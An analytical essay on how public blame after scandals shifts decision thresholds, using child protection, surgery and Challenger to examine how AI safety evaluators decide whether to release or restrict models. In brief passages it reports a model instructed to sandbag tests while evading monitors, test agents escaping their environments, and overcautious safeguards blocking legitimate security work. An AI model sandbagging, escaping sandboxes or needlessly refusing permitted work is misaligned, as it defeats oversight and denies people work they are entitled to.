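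In interviews with Macleod and colleagues, council staff also mentioned the recession, more births, migration and a new police practice of reporting every family with suspected domestic violence. These could have raised applications over several years, but they could hardly explain a 44 percent rise in three weeks. Official advice also changed. In a report the government commissioned after the case, Lord Laming told councils to err on the side of caution when deciding whether to go to court, according to Irwin Mitchell. That report came out in March 2009, too late to have started the surge, but it may have helped sustain it.

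In 2012 Cafcass asked guardians why applications were still rising. Of the 121 who answered, 58 mentioned Peter's case, but they named council practice more often. *Is the case of Baby P still driving a rise in applications* (2012), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, concluded that the case was one part of a wider improvement in how councils worked, and perhaps its trigger. But Peter's case and council practice overlap as explanations. Along with faster legal work and better risk assessments, Guy and colleagues counted as council practice an unwillingness to manage risk without going to court, which fear of blame would produce.

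The publicity brought information as well as blame. Most social workers outside Haringey learned in November 2008 that a mother had deceived professionals through 60 contacts while her son was being tortured. A sensible social worker might have looked again at similar families after learning this, even with no fear of losing their job. The English figures show that the publicity changed decisions, but not how much of the change came from the information and how much from the blame.

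### Inside the councils

The Local Government Association, which represents councils, commissioned Macleod and colleagues' study from the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER). The researchers sent a survey to the directors of children's services at all 152 English councils with child protection duties, and 37 (24 percent) replied. They then interviewed 29 managers, social workers and lawyers at six councils between November 2009 and February 2010. The directors who felt most affected may well have been the most likely to reply to the survey. The respondents were also recalling events from about a year earlier.

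Of the 37 directors, 28 said the case had markedly affected their council, and 25 reported more care applications. All six councils in the interviews had received more referrals after November 2008, and estimates of the increase ranged from 25 to 80 percent. One team leader's referrals rose from about 130 a month to 160 in November and December, then fell to between 120 and 130. At one council, more than half of the referrals that arrived straight after the publicity were not serious enough for an initial assessment. A social worker called Sarah told Community Care that the urgent cases became hard to find among the rest.

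Several people in the NFER interviews talked about defensive practice, which means choosing what protects the decision maker from blame rather than what is best for the people affected. They always said it happened in another team, council or agency. The head of one council's legal team said that other boroughs had lowered their thresholds for going to court but that that council had not. A senior manager supposed that some councils now felt freer to take children into care because leaving them at home might threaten the reputations of those in charge.

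The nearest thing to an admission came from an assistant head of service, who thought a "slight knock in confidence" had led staff to bring forward cases they would once have managed for longer. Macleod and colleagues fairly describe this evidence as conjecture about other people. But applications had risen by a third nationally, and almost nobody would say that their own decisions had changed, so the denials are weak evidence. People may not notice their own standards shifting, and some interviewees warned that the public criticism had made it very hard to talk openly about practice. Asking AI evaluators whether a scandal had made them more cautious would probably be just as uninformative, and a record of their recommendations before and after it would be more useful.

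The changes went in different directions. Sixteen directors said their councils had changed how hard they looked for alternatives to court. Three of these had put more into preventive work, and five were making more use of meetings where the wider family tries to agree how to keep the child safe. Only two said staff were now likely to apply to court sooner. At one of the six councils, managers audited every child protection plan and the number of plans went down, apparently because staff felt reassured that their managers would back them.

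Macleod and colleagues found the clearest effect on morale, which had suffered at 23 of the 37 councils. Interviewees thought the damage would go deeper and last longer than after Victoria Climbié's death. A solicitor said colleagues had high blood pressure, palpitations and migraines. In one county, between 10 and 30 percent of social work posts were vacant, depending on the area. Experienced staff left for temporary agencies, and some managers filled the gaps with new graduates. Families also became harder to work with. Sarah remembered parents asking what she could know, since social workers had let that little boy die.

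Such losses could make judgments worse whether or not anyone becomes more cautious. A newly qualified social worker who has too many cases and faces parents who won't talk will miss things that an experienced one would catch. The courts also slowed down, and some children spent the wait in abusive homes. In Trowbridge, Cafcass took 34 to 40 weeks to allocate guardians and write reports, according to Litigation Letter's *CAFCASS delays*, and Irwin Mitchell reported an average wait of 57 weeks for county courts to make an order.

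### Whether the extra applications were justified

In November 2008 Anthony Douglas, the chief executive of Cafcass, said that the case had made social workers more cautious and that "risk-averse decisions could be damaging". By the following May he was reassured. He said in Family Law's *Cafcass confirm increase in children entering care system* (2009) that there was no evidence that councils were taking children into care needlessly, and that the courts nearly always upheld their applications.

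Cafcass surveyed guardians about the timing of applications made in three different Novembers. *Three weeks in November… five years on* (Cappleman, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) reports the last of these surveys.

| Applications made in | Guardians | Cases | About the right time | Too late | Too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 55 | 82 | 54% | 44% | 2% |
| November 2011 | 203 | 247 | 67% | 29% | 4% |
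| November 2013 | 304 | 391 | 54% | 39% | 5% |

Guardians hardly ever called councils' applications premature, and 25 of the 37 directors in the NFER survey said the proportion granted had not changed. If frightened councils had been taking weak cases to court, guardians should have called many of them premature and judges should have turned down more. Crichton, a family judge quoted in Local Government Lawyer, said councils might have been hyper-cautious in one or two cases, but he and most of his colleagues wanted to ask why councils had not gone to court sooner.

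This is good evidence that before November 2008 councils had been waiting too long to act, especially in cases of chronic neglect. If so, the publicity pushed them toward a better decision threshold, which suggests that blame does not always make judgment worse. A scandal might similarly improve the decisions of a safety team that had been approving releases too easily.

But the surveys have weaknesses. Only about a fifth of the guardians approached for the first survey replied. Guardians judged the timing knowing what had come out since the application, as Cappleman and colleagues acknowledge, and hindsight could easily make a well-timed application look late. Guardians had also followed the same news as everyone else, and Guy and colleagues accept that this informed the guardians' views. In 15 percent of the 2011 cases, guardians thought there had been a workable alternative to going to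 court. Cafcass did not track what happened to the children afterwards, so the surveys cannot show whether fewer of them were hurt because social workers went to court more often.

### Foster-care panics in the United States

Critics of American child protection call a sudden rise in removals of children from their families after a notorious death a "foster-care panic". The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), which campaigns against unnecessary removals, has collected examples. Jess McDonald, who once ran the child welfare department in Illinois, kept an "EKG chart" on which removals spiked in any week when a child's death was on the front page of a Chicago newspaper (NCCPR, 2019). In New York, petitions to the courts were rising even faster than removals. A caseworker there explained that "nobody wants to end up with their face in the Daily News", so staff would "take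 the case to court and let the judge say no" to show that they had tried (NCCPR, 2018).

New York had already seen a large panic in 2006. On January 11, seven-year-old Nixzmary Brown was found beaten to death in Brooklyn, after the city had investigated her family and left her at home. The *New York Post* put her on its front page for nine days in a row. Within a week the city had disciplined six child protection workers. Removals of children from their homes doubled, from 1,944 in 2005 to 3,876 in 2006, and stayed almost that high for five years. The city also found $16 million for more staff and training, so fear may not explain the whole increase. Heath (2023) describes the case in *Government Reactions to Tragedy* and notes that since 2011 more than 50 children known to the city's child protection agency have died each year without any similar reaction.

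Heath then looked for the same pattern across the country. She searched the archives of 108 local newspapers from 1999 to 2019 for stories about children who had died from abuse or neglect. If the number of these stories in a state or large county rose at least three standard deviations above its usual level in a month, she counted a highly publicized death. She treated a cluster of such months as one event, which gave her 60 events. She compared removals in each affected place, for two years before and two years after the event, with removals in places that had no recent event.

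After a highly publicized death, first-time removals of children under ten rose by 19 percent over two years. Most of the rise came from investigators, who became more likely to conclude that a reported child had been mistreated and to remove the child, rather than from more reports by the public. Less publicized deaths had no detectable effect, and the response was smaller or absent when the story ran further back in the newspaper. Heath concludes that agencies respond mainly to scrutiny, because if they were learning about risk from each death, they should respond whether or not the press covered it.

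This separates the effect of blame from the effect of information better than the English figures do, but not completely. Newspapers probably give the most space to deaths that reveal the worst official mistakes, and an agency could learn more from those. Heath's assistant found that 58 percent of the stories were about a child whom the agency had visited before the death. Still, it is hard to believe that an agency learns nothing from the deaths that reporters ignore. If AI companies behave similarly, the amount of press coverage of an incident would predict changes in their safety teams' decisions better than what the incident revealed about the model.

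Other researchers have found similar effects with simpler methods. *Media Reports of Child Deaths and the Relationship to Foster Care Entries and Exits* (Yelderman, Wood and Summers, 2021) found that entries to foster care rose one to two months after news stories about child deaths increased. Fewer children left foster care in the month of the stories, but this reversed a month later. A 2014 study that Heath cites found that one highly publicized death in Ontario led to more removals of older children. Fewer of these children finished high school, and more ended up on welfare.

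### Whether more removals reduced harm

Heath's evidence is more encouraging than the word "panic" suggests. She used past reports to estimate how likely each child was to be investigated again within six months if left at home. Removals increased most among the 10% of children at highest risk and did not increase among the 40% at lowest risk. In the 15 places where she had hospital records, fewer children on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, were hospitalized with injuries or psychiatric problems. Privately insured children, whom agencies seldom investigate, showed no such change.

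On Heath's figures, about six extra removals went with one fewer hospital stay for an injury. Whether that was worth it depends on what happened to the other children, who can expect to spend an average of 21 months in foster care. Heath does not claim to know the right threshold for removal. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* suggests that some of the benefit may not require removal. It compared American children just above and just below the cutoff for an automatic investigation, and found fewer injuries among those just above it in the two months after the referral.

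Before a publicized death, agencies removed Black children at more than twice the rate of White children (62.7 against 28.3 per 10,000 a year), and afterward the gap widened by almost nine per 10,000. Differences in risk did not explain this, since removals rose more for Black children even among children with the same predicted risk. In quieter periods, Black children left at home were also less likely than White children left at home to be investigated again. An agency under pressure may therefore identify dangerous cases fairly well overall and still treat some groups worse.

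NCCPR argues that panics make children less safe, because overworked investigators miss the serious cases. Its *Foster Care Panics* says that deaths often go up during panics. NCCPR's best-known advocate, Richard Wexler, gives the example of Indiana, where removals rose by more than 60 percent between 2013 and 2016. The state averaged 51 child abuse deaths a year during the panic, against 32 in the six years before. But a rise in drug use could have caused both the deaths and the removals, and more deaths could themselves have brought on the panic. Stronger evidence comes from a study of 13 years of American data, described in NCCPR's *Understanding Child Abuse Fatalities*. The study found that removing more children did not reduce deaths. This is compatible with Heath's hospital results, because far more children are injured than killed, and a policy can prevent injuries without visibly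 affecting deaths.

### Cleveland and blame for removing too many children

The Cleveland affair shows that blame can also have the opposite effect. Over a few months in 1987, two pediatricians at a Middlesbrough hospital diagnosed sexual abuse in 121 children, relying heavily on a physical sign whose meaning other doctors disputed. Social workers used emergency orders to keep many of the children from their parents. Most of the children later went home.

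The parents organized, a local member of Parliament took up their cause, and newspapers portrayed the doctors and social workers as zealots who were breaking up innocent families. The inquiry that followed, led by the judge Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, criticized the doctors and social workers for acting too hastily and trusting the diagnosis too much. Some of the children probably had been abused, so the affair was much more complicated than the press coverage suggested.

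Munro does not measure how much the pressure after Cleveland changed decisions, so the evidence here is much weaker than for Baby P. Still, social workers seem to avoid whichever mistake was most recently punished, so the Baby P case does not show that blame always makes them intervene more.

Mistaken removals rarely cause a national scandal, because each family fights its case alone, in a court that usually sits in private. Cleveland was different because so many parents had the same complaint about one hospital at the same time. If several AI companies held back useful models after the same scandal, their customers might complain loudly enough to push safety teams to be less cautious.

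### What lasted, and the cases since 2020

English care applications kept rising until 2012–13, when they reached 11,110. They fell by 5 percent the next year but were still 68 percent above the 2007–08 level. Panic over one case should fade, so it is unlikely to explain all of this increase. Hood, a social work lecturer who studied national trends, found that councils' use of child protection measures rose in almost every year from 2001 to 2014. Between 2009 and 2014 the rate of investigations rose by 65 percent, much faster than referrals. Hood thinks that scandals make a longer trend worse, and that councils had started to use investigations to manage demand from families who mainly needed help.

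The rise was still causing concern in 2018, when *The Care Crisis Review* (Thomas, 2018) examined why care applications and the number of children in care had increased nationally. By then, a decade of cuts to family support was an obvious alternative explanation to the Baby P case. Guardians had already complained in 2012 that a lack of preventive services was sending more families to court.

The next major public outcry followed the killings of two children in 2020. Arthur Labinjo-Hughes, who was six, was killed in Solihull by his father's partner, and Star Hobson, who was 16 months old, was killed in Keighley by her mother's partner. Relatives had reported bruises on both children, and social workers had visited and found no reason to intervene. As with Peter, most of the public learned the details only when the trials ended, which happened within two weeks of each other in December 2021.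 A search for an effect on other families would therefore start with that month. Any effect would be hard to isolate, because the pandemic had disrupted schools, home visits and courts, which distorted the baseline for measuring a rise.

The death of ten-year-old Sara Sharif in Woking in August 2023 immediately became front-page news because her father and stepmother had fled to Pakistan. A jury convicted both of murder in December 2024. Some of the anger fell on the family court, where a judge had approved her move to her father's home in 2019. In January 2025 the Court of Appeal allowed the press to name the judges in her case. Judges are supposed to refuse when frightened council staff ask to remove a child without good reason. If judges too come to expect newspapers to name them after a death, they may find it harder to refuse.

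## How blame leads to excessive caution

Caution becomes excessive when it does more harm than it prevents. How cautious an evaluator or a social worker should be therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is. People who fear blame also consider how an error would harm them, so they give extra weight to avoiding one kind of error or the other.

### The threshold for saying no

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a probability p of being dangerous and must recommend stopping or releasing it. A false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. If the evaluator stops the model, there is a 1 − p chance that it was safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If the evaluator lets it through, the expected cost is pM. Stopping is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

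p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm (F = 1 and M = 9), the threshold is 1/10, and the evaluator should stop any model with more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous.

F and M are losses to everyone affected. Suppose the evaluator also expects personal blame worth 10 for a miss. M rises from 9 to 19 and the threshold falls from 10 to 5 percent, so the evaluator will block models with a 6 or 8 percent chance of danger that should be released. If instead false alarms bring blame worth 5 and misses bring none, F rises from 1 to 6 and the threshold rises to 6/15, or 40 percent, so the evaluator would release a model with a one-in-three chance of being dangerous.

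Blame can therefore make people more or less cautious, depending on which error is noticed and who punishes it. The English press punished a failure to act after Peter Connelly's death, and the removal of children from their families after Cleveland. An AI evaluator may face both kinds of blame, from the public after an incident and from colleagues after a delay. When both are included in the example, the threshold is 6/25, or 24 percent. This evaluator is less cautious than one whom nobody blames, even though the blame for a miss is twice as heavy as the blame for a delay. The threshold would stay at 10 percent only if blame for a miss were nine times as heavy, the same ratio as the harms.

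Enormous harms change the result. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should raise the alarm when the chance of danger exceeds 0.1 percent. Counting the harm of a false alarm as 1, adding blame of 10 for a miss hardly changes that threshold, because the evaluator already has an overwhelming reason to avoid a miss. Adding blame of 5 for a false alarm raises it about sixfold. For the worst dangers, impatient colleagues could therefore distort an evaluator's judgment more than fear of a scandal does. This assumes that the evaluator gives strangers' lives their full weight against a career. The less weight the evaluator gives them, the more either kind of blame will matter.

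### Stopping more cases or telling them apart

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases, but when danger is rare, it also stops many safe cases for each extra dangerous one it catches. Suppose a team gives each of 1,000 cases a test score and stops every case that scores above the threshold. Twenty of the cases are dangerous. The safe cases' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The dangerous cases' scores follow the same curve, shifted up by 1.5. The curves overlap, so some safe cases score higher than some dangerous ones.

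| | Distance between curves | Cut-off | Dangerous cases caught (of 20) | Safe cases stopped (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 65 |
| More caution, same test | 1.5 | 0.75 | 15 | 222 |
| Same cut-off, better test | 2.25 | 1.5 | 15 | 65 |

Halving the cut-off catches about five more dangerous cases but also stops about 157 more safe ones, or 29 extra false alarms for each extra catch. This does more harm than good if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but more good than harm if it is 50 times as bad. A better test catches the same 15 dangerous cases with no extra false alarms, but it may take months to build, and a frightened team can lower its cut-off overnight.

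AI companies can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than the company's previous model and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Making the model refuse more often would not have achieved both. The overview also reports that when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in tests without being caught, the company's monitors could miss it. If a dangerous model can score like a safe one, the curves for safe and dangerous models move closer together, and evaluators must accept more false alarms for each dangerous model they catch.

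### Surgeons with published death rates

Economists have measured something like this shift in doctors. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added each surgeon's. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see things about a patient that the data don't include.

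Even a fair adjustment might not reassure a nervous surgeon, as Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) explain in *Is More Information Better?* A few unlucky deaths could put the surgeon at the bottom of the ranking and ruin a reputation, while a few lucky survivals would bring a much smaller reward. The problem is worse for surgeons who perform few operations, because luck has less chance to average out. It has even less chance at an AI company with only a handful of major releases a year.

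Dranove and colleagues wanted to know what happened to the patients whom surgeons turned away, so they included people who did not have surgery. They used records from 1987 to 1994 for nearly all elderly Americans on Medicare who were hospitalized with a heart attack. These patients arrive as emergencies, so hospitals have little chance to choose among them. The researchers then compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere.

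After the report cards, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier than expected from the trend in other states. They had used 4 to 5 percent less hospital care in the year before surgery. Heart attack patients overall had not become healthier. More of them had bypasses, but the increase was entirely among those who had not been in hospital the previous year. Sicker patients had no more bypasses than before and fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open blocked arteries. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, on a base of 9.4 percent, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a percentage point. Deaths among them rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other.

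Treatment also slowed. The share of heart attack patients who had a catheter examination within a day of arriving fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points. Dranove and colleagues think this was because choosing patients and sending them to the right hospital takes time.

Earlier researchers had praised the report cards because fewer bypass patients died. Dranove and colleagues found the same improvement when they counted only people who had surgery, but they attributed it to surgeons choosing healthier patients. A safety team could similarly improve its record by approving only models and uses that carry hardly any risk.

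Surgeons also admitted their own caution more readily than the English council staff who thought only other councils had become defensive. In a 1996 survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypasses.

The report cards did some good too. More of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better at treating them. The data also cover at most four years, which is too short for all the benefits to appear. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from this and later work that report cards improve quality only when the public can see them, which is also when doctors start avoiding risky patients. If so, it will be hard to keep the benefit of publicity without the harm.

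### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

Defensive medicine is treatment that doctors give to protect themselves from lawsuits. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) points out that it is hard to measure because researchers seldom find similar patients who differ in whether they can sue. The American military allows this comparison because active-duty patients treated at military hospitals cannot sue for negligence, but their dependents can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital.

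In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences, along with closures of hospitals on military bases, which changed where people got care for reasons unrelated to their health. They found that immunity from lawsuits cut spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients, though they call this evidence suggestive. According to the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, much of the difference seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests.

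Five percent is a small effect, given that these patients had lost the right to sue, and it is far smaller than the jump in care applications after Baby P. One reason may be that insurance normally pays the damages when an American doctor loses a malpractice case, but social workers have no similar protection from a newspaper campaign. An evaluator named in the press after an AI disaster would be closer to the social worker's position, so the medical figure may be a poor guide to the size of the effect on evaluators.

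### Delays, restrictions and tests for show

An evaluator with too low a threshold might ask for another month of testing on a model that is very probably safe. Some delays since the Hugging Face break-in have been deliberate. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also gave staff 30 minutes to establish that a serious monitoring alert is a false positive, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The rule is sensible for a possible break-in, when a pause may last only a few hours. Applying it to a whole release could hold up a model indefinitely, because nobody can conclusively show that a model is harmless.

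Restrictions can also be too broad. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the limits would block some work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses before attackers found them. Wrongly blocking this work can leave a hospital open to attack, and nobody is likely to trace the attack to an overcautious evaluator.

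Fear of another scandal might explain some of these restrictions. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and OpenAI says its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. The company has since strengthened those safeguards. But Astra is much better at hacking than earlier models, which is probably enough to justify the restrictions.

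Evaluators can also run tests mainly because having run them will look good in a later inquiry. Sarah, the social worker who described the surge in referrals after Baby P, told Community Care that staff carried out too many assessments "to no real purpose" except to cover their services if something went wrong. An evaluator might similarly run another benchmark that measures the same thing as earlier ones.

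OpenAI's tests of Astra include an example of extra testing that was worth doing. The model scored 100 percent on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training, so evaluators built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. The new test was worth running because a low score would have changed what the evaluators believed, whereas a test is probably only for show if no possible result would change the recommendation.

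### Restricting a model because nobody can rule out danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, without having established that the model needed them. The safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, were for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, and that some outside testers thought it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was capable of giving this kind of help. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told the press much the same, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

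This could be a false alarm, but it was probably not excessive caution. A miss could have helped somebody start an epidemic, while a false alarm would do fairly little harm. Customers still got the model, and the new filters blocked a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic admitted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions, and it let vetted users apply for exemptions. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* also reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. With F that low and M that high, the company should act on even a very small probability that the model had crossed it.

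Blame does not seem to have driven the decision either. Anthropic had started planning the safeguards after its previous release, partly to practice using them before they became essential. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which is critical of the company, notes that Anthropic had mostly avoided scandals. Two months later, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI chose to treat its own new product as highly capable in biology and chemistry. AI companies were therefore already taking such precautions before the incidents of 2026, and a study of how blame affects them would need to use that as its baseline.

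The closest counterpart in 2026 is OpenAI's pause on Astra, which also began because the company could not rule out a danger. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company made the decision after only a few days of tests and paused only internal work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution".

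A company under heavy public pressure can still be cautious for good reasons. OpenAI had already received plenty of bad publicity when it slowed Astra. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's test agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks. Yet the precaution proved right, because in further tests Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI released the first public version, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

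On September 30, Google temporarily withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Three leading companies have now restricted a model or its use as a precaution. This makes it easier for an evaluator elsewhere to recommend the same and harder to recommend anything else.

A rule of restricting any model whose danger nobody can rule out ignores the harm a false alarm would do. In practice, it sets the threshold for restriction at the lowest probability of danger that tests can exclude. If the best tests can only show that the chance of danger is below 5 percent, the threshold is 5 percent for every model. The rule also suits an evaluator who fears blame, because writing "we cannot rule it out" counts as a warning if disaster follows and is not wrong if no disaster occurs.

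### Whether blame corrects a lax threshold

This assumes that the threshold was about right before anyone was blamed. Critics of AI companies would say that commercial pressure had pushed it much too high, and that blame lowers it to where it should have been.

Good evidence supports this view. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model as capable as the one it had before Astra is trained or tested with tools. According to Obsolete, an OpenAI employee boasted in spring 2025 that releases were accelerating, days before the company had to withdraw an update. Child protection offers some support too, since court guardians rarely thought the extra applications after Baby P came too early.

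The threshold formula shows how much blame such a correction might take. Suppose commercial pressure adds 5 to the penalty for a false alarm, which raises the threshold to 40 percent instead of the correct 10 percent. Blame of 10 for a miss lowers it only to 24 percent. Returning it to 10 percent would take blame of 45, and evaluators would become too cautious only if blame exceeded that. If companies feel close to that much pressure to release, even a severe public reaction could improve evaluators' judgments.

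But blame follows the incidents that make news, so a scandal about hacking will make a company more careful about hacking even if its weakest safeguards are against biological weapons. Blame may also fall on the wrong people. An executive under commercial pressure could have a threshold of 40 percent while a frightened evaluator has a threshold of 5 percent. These will not average out to a sensible decision, and the executive may learn to discount the evaluator's warnings, including the important ones.

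The pressure after the Hugging Face incident probably led OpenAI to fix an error in how it monitored its tests, which had left dangerous activity unwatched. It is much less clear that the same pressure improved decisions about which cybersecurity work the public could do with Astra.

### Telling correction from excess

The most direct evidence of whether a team has become too cautious after a scandal would be the share of the extra cases it stops that are dangerous. In the worked example, the more cautious team stopped about 162 extra cases, of which only about 3 percent were dangerous. If the right threshold is 10 percent, that team is too cautious. With the same threshold, the old policy would have been too lax if 20 percent of the extra cases had been dangerous. The total number of cases the team stopped would not be enough to tell whether it was too cautious.

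Companies release too few models to count in this way, but they handle enormous numbers of requests. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would track how often its filters wrongly blocked harmless material. If a company published that rate before and after an incident, along with the number of dangerous requests it caught, outsiders could see whether it had become better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones or was just blocking more of both. The company would also have to find out what happened to the people it refused, because researchers who counted only the patients who had surgery thought the report cards seemed like a success.

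For whole releases, an experiment would be more practical. A company could keep the test results from past models, remove the names, and ask evaluators how likely each model is to be dangerous and whether they would release it. It could then repeat this with similar evaluators after a public incident. If the second group gave the same probabilities but rejected more models, the threshold for rejection would have fallen. If the probabilities had risen too, the evaluators might have learned something from the incident, or fear might have biased their reading of the evidence. Including some models whose dangers later became clear would help to separate those two explanations.

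## How blame leads to overconfident go/no-go calls

An evaluator can have a sensible decision threshold and still sound much too sure of the answer. Psychologists measure overconfidence by asking people hard true-or-false questions, such as whether London has more inhabitants than Paris, and how certain they are of each answer. Average confidence is usually well above the percentage of correct answers, as Tetlock and Mellers explain in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011). A go/no-go call doesn't include a confidence rating, but it is overconfident if it leads the people who rely on it to think the evidence is stronger than it is.

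Blame doesn't obviously make people overconfident, since hedging seems safer. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers think decades of criticism have taught American intelligence agencies to qualify their estimates so heavily that nobody can prove them wrong. In one invented example, analysts predict that North Korea will quite likely go on as before, but that its new leadership might bring sharp changes in either direction, a forecast that would look right whatever happened.

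A company either releases a model or doesn't, so an evaluator who has to make a go/no-go call can't hedge like this. Blame therefore seems most likely to produce false certainty when someone insists on a definite answer.

### Turning a probability into an answer

A company might treat a model as dangerous if it completes at least 10 of 50 hacking tasks. If a new model completes nine, the evaluator reports that it has not crossed the threshold. Nine out of 50 is 18 percent, but with so few tasks the model's true success rate could plausibly be from 10 to 31 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). A model with a true rate of 25 percent would still complete nine or fewer about one time in six.

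The company has to set a threshold, and setting it in advance at least stops people from moving it when they dislike the result. But an executive who reads only that the model did not cross the threshold can't tell whether it completed nine tasks or none. An evaluator who fears blame has little reason to add that detail. If the model later causes harm, an evaluator who reported only that it stayed below the threshold can point to the rule, while one who called it borderline and still approved it will have to explain why.

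People can also rely on a test result where it no longer means much. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that good benchmark scores do not establish safety, because accidents often come from how a system's parts interact. One of their examples is Boeing, which told regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX airliner had already proved itself on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. An evaluator who applies a reassuring result from one model to its successor takes a similar risk.

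Asking a named person to sign off on a decision turns a question about the degree of risk into a personal yes or no. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather because they feared that rubber seals in the boosters would fail in the cold. NASA managers objected, Thiokol managers overruled the engineers, and a Thiokol vice president signed a recommendation to launch. The seals failed and seven astronauts died. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told the presidential commission that NASA had in effect made them prove that the launch was unsafe, when they would normally have had to prove that it was safe. The data were too patchy to prove either, so the outcome of the argument depended on which side had the burden of proof.

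The Challenger launch decision is poor evidence that blame causes false certainty. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign off on the launch and told NASA that he would not want to be the one explaining it to a board of inquiry. The prospect of blame made him less willing to approve the launch, and the pressure for a firm answer came from NASA, Thiokol's customer.

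### Experiments on accountability

McDonald thought about that inquiry before he had committed himself to launching. In experiments, this timing matters a good deal. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants believed that their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions, on tape, to another participant. The researchers described this other participant as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Some people wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and others did so afterwards.

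Coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who called the death penalty barbaric and could not see why anyone disagreed scored 1. Someone torn between disgust at certain crimes and worry about executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position taken first |
|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
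| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability made people's thinking more complex when they did not know the listener's views and had not yet taken a position. Once they had taken one, expecting to justify it made their thinking simpler, and they mostly produced reasons why they were right. More socially anxious participants showed some sign of being more self-critical before they committed and more defensive afterward, though this was an exploratory finding in groups of about 40.

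People who knew the listener's views moved toward them. On a seven-point scale where higher scores were more liberal, people expecting a liberal listener averaged 5.49, those expecting a conservative averaged 4.37, and those who were anonymous averaged 4.80. They moved only if they had written down their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues take this to mean that participants had tried to see the issue as the listener would and had partly come to agree. If that is right, an evaluator who drifts toward the chief executive's view of a model may sincerely believe it.

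These are small differences on a seven-point scale, and complicated reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer. Nobody's job was at risk, either. An earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock and colleagues summarize, came closer to real blame. Decision makers put the most extra resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board of directors. An evaluator who approved a model last month and is now hearing the first complaints about it is in much the same position.

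Tetlock and Kim found in 1987 that people who expected to justify their predictions about other people's personalities were less overconfident. Making a judgment more important, on its own, increased overconfidence. High stakes could therefore make evaluators too sure of themselves even without blame.

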